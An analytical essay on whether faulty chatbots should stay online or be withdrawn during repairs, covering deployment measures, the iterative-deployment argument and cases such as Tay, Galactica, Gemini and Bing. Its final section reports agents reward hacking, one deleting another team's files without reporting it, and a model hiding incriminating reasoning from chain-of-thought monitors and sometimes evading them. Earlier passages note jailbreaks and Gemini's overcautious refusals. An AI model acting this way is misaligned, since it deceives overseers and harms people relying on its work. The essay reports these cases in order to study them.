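# Keeping flawed chatbots online while they are repaired, or taking them down: the arguments and how the decision is made

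## What it means to keep a chatbot online or to withdraw it

A chatbot is a computer program that people converse with in ordinary language. The most widely used ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce new text piece by piece. Developers release chatbots with faults, some known in advance and others discovered only once the public is using them. If a repair is days or months away, the developer has to decide what to offer users in the meantime. It can leave the chatbot as it is, disable the faulty part, restore an older version, or take the service down. Whatever it chooses can affect many people, since 700 million or more use leading AI systems each week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

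### How developers build a chatbot and change it

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Engineers start with a base model that has already learned from general text, and train it further on examples of good answers written by people or by other models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a set of signals scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts shapes how the chatbot behaves. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's parameters or "weights". A bad habit such as flattery isn't stored in a single line that a programmer could delete, so changing the model itself usually means training it again.

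Developers also put safeguards around the model. Filters check what users type and what the model answers. A system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places before every conversation, sets the tone and the rules. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared two versions of ChatGPT's system prompt and found that the older one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Filters and system prompts are much quicker to change than the model's weights. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI released a new system prompt on a Sunday night and took about another day to restore the previous model.

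Before releasing a new version, developers test its abilities and behaviour, a step called pre-deployment evaluation. Failing a launch-blocking test stops the release, while developers only record the results of the other tests. In spring 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and the company used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress.

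Hardly any repair requires taking a chatbot offline, because the developer can prepare a new version while the old one runs and then move users to it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year while ChatGPT stayed online. Withdrawing a chatbot therefore protects people until it is repaired, but speeds up the repair only if the lost business makes the company hurry.

### The faults in question

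A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) classifies hallucination as a structural property of models that learn by predicting the next piece of text. Letting the model look up documents before it answers reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. It appears to come from the stage of training where human ratings steer the model. This fits OpenAI's explanation that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users can favour the more agreeable answer.

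A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Training against jailbreaks improved during 2025, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still estimated that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

The last of the four faults is poor handling of distress and danger, and it is older than today's chatbots. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) reprints an exchange from a 2018 experiment with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. A participant mentioned taking the opioid OxyContin and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until ten. The experimenters rated the potential harm as death. Dinan and colleagues argue that better data and model design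 can reduce plainly offensive output, but that a system that gives dangerous advice or agrees with a hateful remark first has to recognise the kind of situation it is in, which makes these failures harder to repair.

The faults also interact. According to the 2026 survey, a model that better resists one kind of attack can be more sycophantic in ordinary conversation. This complicates any demand to keep a chatbot offline "until it is fixed". That condition can be met at a definite point when the fault is a specific bad update, but hallucination in general may never be fully fixed, in which case the demand amounts to a permanent ban unless someone names a tolerable error rate.

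### The measures between doing nothing and shutting down

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's possible responses into five groups. The paper focuses on catastrophic misuse, such as help with designing a pathogen, but the same controls work for everyday faults. The table below adds rollback, which the paper mentions only in passing and which means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one while the service stays up.

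| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users: blocking some people, or admitting only a vetted list | Misuse by the people shut out | The full model for everyone else |
| Limits on volume: caps on prompts, outputs or number of users | Harm that depends on speed or scale | Every function, with each single answer as faulty as before |
| Limits on functions: output filters, forced restarts of long sessions, less autonomy | The faulty function or topic, as far as the filter catches it | All other functions |
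| Limits on uses: a ban on high-stakes applications, a narrower model, no access to outside tools | Harm in the banned settings, if the developer can detect such use | General conversation |
| Rollback | Faults that the latest version introduced | The whole service, with the older version's faults |
| Shutdown: removal from the market, powering off, deletion | All use through the developer | Copies that others hold, and rival products |

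The first four rows are forms of restriction, in which the model stays online but some of its functions, topics or users are cut off or limited. The last row is withdrawal, which ends all public access, either temporarily (suspension) or permanently (retirement).

The choice of measure depends a good deal on the fault. A cap on prompts slows a disinformation campaign but does almost nothing to protect a person in distress, who can come to harm in one conversation. Rollback helps only if the older version lacks the fault, so it can undo a bad update but can't fix hallucination, which every version has. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too when it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem.

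They also work through two invented incidents that show where the line to shutdown might run. In one, users combine a model with other software into agents that run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The company brings back a cap on prompts per hour, exempts customers such as emergency services, and lifts the cap some months later. In the other, attackers get dangerous biological instructions out of a model faster than the company can patch the holes. The company considers keeping access for vetted customers, concludes that attackers could take over those accounts, and removes the model entirely. What separates the two is whether a narrower measure would hold. (In the second story the company also moves its safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human staff, which it can do only if it has prepared for that.)

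A chatbot can be withdrawn in one country and stay online in others. In 2023 OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, while access elsewhere did not change. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from three databases, and separates limits on the system itself from limits on where and by whom it may be used. The block in Italy was a limit on where ChatGPT could be used, whereas OpenAI's changes to how it answers questions about personal problems limited the system itself.

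### Hosted and open-weight models

All of these measures depend on the developer still controlling the model. Users reach a hosted model through the developer's servers, so the developer can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the copies keep working after the developer withdraws it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them.

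In the autumn of 2025, Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, its web tool for developers, after Gemma invented criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a United States senator. Google said that Gemma was for developers and researchers and not for answering factual questions, Fortune (2025) reported. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2025), in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, answered that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect. Blackburn said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, and she told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them. Google could have shut down Gemini, a hosted product, within hours, but it had no way to shut down the copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded.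 Removing Gemma from AI Studio did cut off people who had no copy of their own.

So a developer that publishes a model's weights in effect gives up the option to withdraw it later. A developer can also lose that option by accident. Meta gave the first version of its Llama model only to researchers who filled out a form, but VentureBeat (2023) reported that someone posted a download link to the weights about a week later.

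### Tay, Galactica and Gemini's pictures of people

Microsoft's Tay is the simplest case of withdrawal. The company launched the experimental chatbot on Twitter on a Wednesday in March 2016, users soon had it posting racist and otherwise offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that by Friday the head of research, Peter Lee, was "deeply sorry". Microsoft withdrew Tay fully and gave its users no replacement. They hardly needed one, because nobody had come to depend on a chatbot less than a day old. O'Brien and colleagues make the same observation and worry that companies may become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it. Microsoft later ran another chatbot, Zo, which had faults of its own, such as agreeing when told that women exaggerate their problems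 at work.

When Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, it removed a convenient way of using the model, but the open-weight model itself stayed in circulation. Meta had trained Galactica on 48 million scientific papers, among other material, and opened the demo in November 2022. It took the demo down three days later, after an outcry over plausible nonsense in scientific prose. In a statement quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team spoke of a pause and said that researchers could still have the models. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, noted that the code remained available for anyone to use. The model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, still offers the largest version for download, with a warning that it is "often prone to hallucination".

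Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, openly admitting that it had the same fault. Whether to withdraw a model often depends on what users would have without it, and what would happen to them. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training text. If that is right, anyone who moved from Galactica to ChatGPT was no better protected. But the comparison comes from the company that built Galactica, and the risk also depends on how much people trust a tool. Meta had advertised Galactica for summarising papers and writing encyclopedia articles, which invites more trust than a general chatbot does. Pineau said Meta took it down to keep people from being misled into using it.

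Google's decision in February 2024 was much narrower. Three weeks after Gemini began generating images, Google stopped it from generating images of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as historical scenes. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts. Under this restriction, users kept Gemini's text functions and could still get images of people from other companies' image generators.

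The repair took about six months. Google then announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return with a new image model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers writing in English and later for others. In a staged release like this, a small or vetted group gets access first, and the developer widens access as evidence comes in. Google added that the tool would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals or depictions of minors.

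In the post that explained the pause, Raghavan conceded that Gemini's text answers would still contain hallucinations, and recommended Google Search for reliable information on current events. Google thus stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people but kept its text answers online despite a known fault. Embarrassment surely played a part, but there is also a technical reason. Engineers can block pictures of people as a category, whereas hallucinations occur in answers on any subject, and there is no way to block only the false answers.

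### Keeping a model up, releasing a new one, pausing research

Holding back a new model, withdrawing one already in use and pausing research differ in what the public loses, though people often argue about them as if they were one decision. If a developer holds back a new model, users keep the one they have and miss an improvement. If it withdraws a model already in use, they lose something they may have built their work or habits around. A pause in research takes nothing away from current users, but it doesn't help them either, because the chatbot with the known fault stays online. It is consistent to want ChatGPT to stay online and its successor to be delayed, or to want a particular chatbot withdrawn immediately while the research behind it continues.

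Most developers practise iterative deployment, which means releasing successive versions of a system and using what they learn from real use to repair the current version and prepare the next. A repair to the model is therefore a release with its own tests, and it can go wrong. A rule that stopped all new versions would also leave the known faults in the current version unrepaired.

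## The argument that only public use reveals the faults

Developers usually defend iterative deployment as a safety measure: they say they can't find all of a chatbot's faults until people use it. The argument grew up around the release of new models, but it applies to a model already online as well, because a developer that takes a chatbot down also stops learning from its users. It has five premises:

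1. Tests before release miss important faults.
2. Real use reveals them.
3. Developers turn what they see into repairs.
4. The harm in the meantime is tolerable and mostly reversible.
5. No smaller exposure would teach as much.

If all five premises hold, the developer's best option is to release the chatbot to the public and keep it online during repairs. The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise, which often goes unstated. The first four show at most that somebody has to use the model before its developer can repair it, and that somebody could be a few hundred employees or a few thousand volunteers.

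### How OpenAI makes the argument

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) draws on nearly two years in which outside developers and researchers built applications on GPT-3, an earlier language model. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection systems largely around the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content. It later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam for dubious medical products and having the model play out racist fantasies.

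OpenAI also misjudged the risk from long texts. It capped how much GPT-3 could write at once because people had written long misleading texts by hand in earlier propaganda campaigns. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater risk.

Both findings support premise 2, but they support premise 5 less strongly because OpenAI made them while it still controlled who had access. GPT-3 began as a private beta, the company kept a waitlist until shortly before it published these lessons, and it worked with only a small number of customers when it studied long texts.

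In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the argument to a view of how AI progresses. The company wrote that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks) arriving in a single jump. On this "discontinuous" view, developers can learn little about the dangerous system from today's, and can practise for it only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI now expects a "continuous" series of gradually more useful systems, in which lessons from the current one carry over to the next and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

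Whether progress is smooth matters to the argument only when a developer wants to use today's chatbot to prepare for later ones. A developer repairing a fault in today's chatbot is studying the model that has the fault, whether or not progress is smooth. Even if progress is perfectly smooth, it doesn't follow that a billion people have to use each model along the way.

Some critics also doubt that AI systems will keep changing gradually. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. Trager doubts that OpenAI's successive systems will always differ so little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports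 iterative deployment for now but expects sudden changes that will make existing safeguards stop working. He thinks the practice can be great only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

OpenAI itself accepts that premise 4 may not always hold. It says a future model's risks may become unacceptable despite the benefits, in which case it might restrict the model to controlled settings or trusted users, or release only tools the model has produced.

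### What tests miss and users find

Tests miss faults partly because they use so few prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in public use handle billions a day. If a fault turns up in one conversation in 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of triggering it, even if the prompts are exactly like real ones.

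OpenAI reported in 2022 that academic test sets often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some measured only gender bias about occupations, for instance, and others used multiple-choice questions, although people mostly ask a chatbot to write something.

A model may also be able to distinguish tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled about 99% or more of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 behaves better when tested, but it makes a good test result harder to trust. I think Premise 1 is the best supported of the five.

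Real use also supplies the user's reaction, which a test set lacks. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro that deletes certain data. The request is ambiguous, ChatGPT writes code that deletes entire rows, and the fault comes to light only when the user runs it and complains of losing everything. Sheahan, a researcher at OpenAI, had AI models search past conversations for users whose mood got worse and then judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The AI judges also picked out some faults that the users apparently hadn't noticed.

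The record on premise 3 is more mixed. After its experience with GPT-3, OpenAI built classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, to detect hate speech, self-harm and other prohibited content. It then used them to clean the training data for later models. But it admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy. Nor does seeing a fault always help to cure it. Developers have watched chatbots hallucinate on an enormous scale for years, and the chatbots still do it. (Whether public use speeds up repairs enough to justify the harm is a further question.)

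Premise 4 conflates undoing a change to a hosted model with undoing what users have already done on the chatbot's advice. A developer can do only the first, as OpenAI did within days when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025. Hosting is still an advantage, and Mowshowitz argues that a developer can responsibly be much bolder with a hosted model than with an open-weight one because it has better options if something goes wrong. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public".

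### GPT-2 and Brundage's objection

OpenAI cites GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, as an example of outsized caution. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model but at first published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It published a model of 355 million parameters in May, one of 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, nine months after the first.

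OpenAI used the time between releases to study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University examined how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. In May, OpenAI published sample outputs from all four sizes so that others could train detectors before the largest models were out. Its staff watched online forums and found some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no evidence that anyone there was misusing the model. They warned that governments and other skilled groups would be harder to observe.

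Miles Brundage, who later led policy research at OpenAI and has since left, objected in March 2025 to the company's new account of this episode. Nolan quotes Brundage as saying that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump to general intelligence.

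Brundage is not a neutral source, because he helped write both the 2019 report and the 2022 lessons. But the 2019 report was written at the time, and it supports this account. According to the report, OpenAI used findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones, which is a reasonable definition of iterative deployment. By the time OpenAI published the full model, other groups had already released larger ones. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that later developers would have a test case of a complete staged release.

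So iterative deployment can be slow and narrow or fast and broad, and the principle alone gives no reason to prefer a fast, broad release. A developer that wants one has to argue for it separately, on the basis of premise 5.

Whether OpenAI was *too* cautious with GPT-2 is harder to say. In remarks quoted by Willison, Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the 2019 report, has since stressed how hard it is to predict when a risk will arrive and how widespread and severe it will be. Clark calls this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. Mowshowitz replies in effect that the fears look silly only in hindsight, and that the point was to test them while OpenAI could still switch the model off. That last point isn't quite right about GPT-2, because OpenAI published the weights at every stage and couldn't recall them afterwards, though it could still refuse to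 publish the next size.

Brundage's larger worry was the burden of proof. Brundage read the 2025 document as favouring release and treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The same choice arises once a chatbot is online. Two developers could both truthfully say they practise iterative deployment, even though one might leave its chatbot up until somebody proves serious harm, while the other might widen access only after showing that the last group of users used it safely.

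### How many conversations it takes

Premise 5 is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a failure occurs on average once in *N* conversations, and that the conversations are independent of one another. A single conversation goes by without the failure with probability 1 − 1/*N*, and *n* conversations in a row do so with probability (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the chance of never seeing it must be 5%:

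$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/N)} \approx 3N$$

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *N* is large, ln(1 − 1/*N*) is about −1/*N*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the exact answer is 299,572, or about 300,000.

The table assumes a service with a billion conversations a week, which is a small number for a mass service. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed a billion active users, most of them on ChatGPT, so the assumption works out to only about one conversation per user each week. The table compares this service with an invented group of 10,000 testers who each have five conversations a day.

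| How often the failure occurs | Conversations needed | Time with 10,000 testers | Time on the mass service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About an hour and a half | 2 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 days | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 600 days | 5 hours |

Premise 5 looks false for the first two kinds of failure. Ten thousand testers would find them within a week, and a developer that released the model to everyone would have little left to learn about whether they exist after the first few minutes. The developer might still have good reasons to keep the service up, but those would concern what users get from it. The testers would need more than a year and a half to find the rarest kind, so public use does have an advantage there.

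A single sighting may not be enough, since a reviewer can easily take one odd answer for a fluke. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search for new kinds of misbehaviour would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. They wanted to be 95% sure of missing none, even if there were ten new kinds to find. With about 700,000 sampled conversations, they could then count on catching only misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. By that standard, catching a 1-in-*N* failure takes roughly 20*N* conversations instead of 3*N*. A 1-in-100,000 failure would take 2 million, or 40 days with the 10,000 testers, which is slow but feasible.

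### What the count leaves out

The formula counts failures that occur, but somebody still has to recognise them. If reviewers and users together notice only one failure in ten, the developer needs ten times as many conversations. Hallucinations are especially easy to miss, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. If nobody can recognise a fault, more conversations don't help, whether they come from a public release or a small trial.

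The sample also has to include people who would encounter the fault. If one conversation in 1,000 is in a certain small language, and a fault appears in one of every 1,000 of those, it occurs once in a million conversations across the whole service. A random sample would need about 3 million conversations to be likely to catch it, while a trial that deliberately recruited speakers of the language would need only 3,000. A trial without any speakers would never find it. Recruiting is harder when the people at risk are, for example, in a mental-health crisis, because a developer can't decently enlist them as testers, and they are among the people a faulty chatbot can hurt most.

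Who chooses the testers therefore matters as much as how many there are. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use, and suggests that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. It adds that this would reassure outside auditors who might fear losing access after reporting something unflattering. Conversations with the same person also tend to resemble each other, so 300,000 conversations with 300 enthusiasts reveal less than the formula implies.

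Some harms build up over weeks, such as a growing dependence on the chatbot or a false belief that it keeps reinforcing. A harm that takes six weeks of daily use to develop won't appear in five weeks, however many people use the chatbot. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. For these harms, the rule of three applies to the number of people followed over time. To detect a harm that affects one regular user in 1,000, the developer would have to follow about 3,000 users for the full six weeks. A staged release can easily include that many users, provided the developer is willing to wait.

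### Learning from a few users, or from old conversations

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that can work on its own for long periods. Limited, monitored use by a small group inside the company exposed faults that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI concludes that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, which is true in Brundage's sense of the term. The episode supports the first three premises but counts against the fifth, because the company found these faults before any public release. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and people who work at an AI company are a poor sample of the public, so they could hardly have shown how the model would treat a lonely teenager.

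Developers can also reuse past conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. AI graders then counted the faults. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

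The method was less successful at forecasting exact rates. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it did no better on average than assuming that the new model, GPT-5.4, would behave like the previous one. One fault was that the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to remove.

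Replaying old conversations relies on earlier public use, but it shows that a company with years of records needs the public less each time. Outsiders can do a rougher version. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, it correctly predicted about 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more.

Another approach is to estimate how likely a failure is before it has happened. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a given prompt would produce a harmful answer. This probability can be well above zero even if the first few answers are harmless. They found that the highest of these probabilities follows a regular upward trend as the number of prompts grows, so they could extend the trend from a small test to a much larger one. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of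 the cases involving misuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar success using 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the risk in the rest. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release, and both methods rely on the test prompts resembling the later ones.

Very rare failures are still the best case for premise 5. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance that it would is about 10%. At a billion conversations a week, a service would produce about a hundred such failures. Public use would reveal the fault, but if each case is a catastrophe, premise 4 is false and public use is an unacceptable way to find it. The two premises are both true mainly for faults that are very rare and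 fairly mild, which a developer has less reason to hurry to fix.

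## The argument that the faults are shrinking fast

Developers can also defend leaving a faulty chatbot online by arguing that the fault will soon be much rarer, so withdrawing the chatbot now would deny people a useful tool over a passing problem. This argument is just as good if engineers do all the repair work in a laboratory, without the public's help. It depends on a forecast of how fast the fault will shrink, and on the harm in the meantime being small compared with the good the chatbot does.

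### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft came close to making this argument in February 2023 about the chatbot it had just added to its search engine, Bing. Only a limited group of users had access, and within about a week some were getting strange replies. Prakash (2023) reported that the chatbot claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a journalist. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, wrote that a conversation with it had unsettled him so deeply that he couldn't sleep, according to GeekWire.

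Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes picked up the tone of the user's prompts. Microsoft thought most people would never run into this. It reported that 71% of users had given the answers a thumbs-up, and it promised "daily improvement". It also made the argument from public use, writing that it couldn't develop such a product solely in the lab. The post didn't discuss withdrawing the chatbot.

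In *The rise and fall of Microsoft's new Bing*, Marcus (2023) pointed to a Change.org petition to take Bing down and recalled how briefly Tay and Galactica had stayed online.

On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to 50 turns a day and five per session, where a turn is one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) quotes the company as saying that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The trouble tended to start at around 15 questions, so a cap of five kept users well below that point.

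Users did lose something, because the chatbot also began to refuse "personal" questions, which according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* included "How are you?". Five days after the first cap, Microsoft raised it to six turns per session and 60 a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. Microsoft later introduced a choice of tones, from "Precise" to "Creative", and said it intended to raise the session limit further.

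Bing stayed online, but the episode is a poor test of the argument that faults are shrinking fast. The cap ended long sessions on the day it took effect, before anyone had repaired the model. Microsoft then raised the cap by only one turn, which suggests it didn't think it had fixed the fault in a week.

### If the repair is near, a withdrawal is short

People who want the chatbot offline can also cite the forecast of a quick repair. If the fault will be gone in three weeks, users need to do without the chatbot for only three weeks.

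Suppose the repair takes *T* weeks, and each week the fault does harm worth *h* and the chatbot does good worth *b*. Leaving it online means accepting harm of *hT*, and withdrawing it means giving up good worth *bT*. *T* multiplies both amounts, so the choice depends only on whether *h* is larger than *b*. A faster repair reduces the loss from a wrong choice, but it doesn't change which choice is better.

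Speed does matter if a withdrawal also has a fixed cost *F*, however short it is. Business customers may have to rebuild their software around another model, for example, and some users may leave for good. Withdrawal is then the better choice only if

$$hT > bT + F, \quad\text{or}\quad T > \frac{F}{h-b},$$

assuming that *h* is larger than *b*. With *h* = 3, *b* = 1 and *F* = 10, a withdrawal is worthwhile only if the repair will take more than five weeks. This is the sound version of the argument: a near repair is a good reason to stay online when stopping and restarting is itself expensive. For Tay it cost users almost nothing, and for a service with a billion users it could cost a great deal.

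The calculation also assumes that the repair will be finished by some date. Many faults only become gradually rarer, so a developer who promises a fix "soon" needs to give a specific target, such as one bad answer in 1,000 by June. Without a target, the developer can repeat the argument every month. Developers could make this argument about hallucination in February 2023, and they still can in December 2026.

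### Errors about the news

A fair answer to whether the faults are shrinking has to compare results from the same test over time. Two groups have repeated their tests of how chatbots handle the news, and they got rather different results from each other.

The BBC reported in February 2025 that 51% of chatbots' answers to questions about its news had significant problems. That October, the European Broadcasting Union published a larger study in which the BBC took part. The figure for the BBC's questions was 37%, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. That is a fall of more than a quarter in the eight months between the two publications. At that pace, the share of flawed answers would halve about every 17 months, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

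The larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), is best known for finding a significant problem in 45% of answers. That figure can't be compared with the BBC's earlier 51% because it pools the work of 22 broadcasters in 14 languages. The study does show that the chatbots differed widely. Google's Gemini had a significant problem with sources, such as crediting a claim to the wrong outlet, in 72% of its answers, while every other chatbot was below 25%.

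NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, asks chatbots about false claims that are circulating online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, the chatbots stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard counts each response as a false claim, a non-response or a debunk, so the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction and division.

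| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots corrected more falsehoods but also spread more of them. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly says that answering more prompts and searching the web made the chatbots more useful for some prompts while amplifying misinformation. False answers and non-answers together fell from 49% to 35%, so the chatbots improved if a false answer is no worse than no answer, but deteriorated if it is much worse. The last row counts against the more favorable reading, because the chatbots were wrong more often even among the questions they did answer.

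The size of the increase depends heavily on which months are compared. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-claim rate of 20%, hardly above the 18% of the previous August. The combined failure rate was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the false-claim rate for January 2026 at a little over 28%. That edition used ten false claims, so a single claim repeated by every chatbot would have added ten percentage points. The results vary too much to establish a steady rise or fall.

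In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots. The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The questions and scoring differed from those used in the series, so this result can't be added to it as a sign of improvement.

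NPR's experiment also shows how repeating a test can mislead. NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI search summaries had failed, and those questions no longer produce a summary. If NPR asked them again, Bing would do better, but the fix may not have affected any other questions.

### Agents that cheat

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Agents sometimes cheat by meeting the formal test of success without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test case in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

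The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for three successive OpenAI models in tests of hacking skill by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had 475 runs, so chance alone can move a rate of about 12% by three percentage points either way, and the figures are consistent with no change. AISI counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An AI monitor reads the record of each run and may miss some cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

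OpenAI then reported a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, and it was also significantly harder to jailbreak.

However, a count of flags becomes weaker evidence as the model gets better at avoiding them. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, which monitors read. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Still, a halving of flags is too large to dismiss, and OpenAI says its evaluations as a whole show Astra breaking safety restrictions less often.

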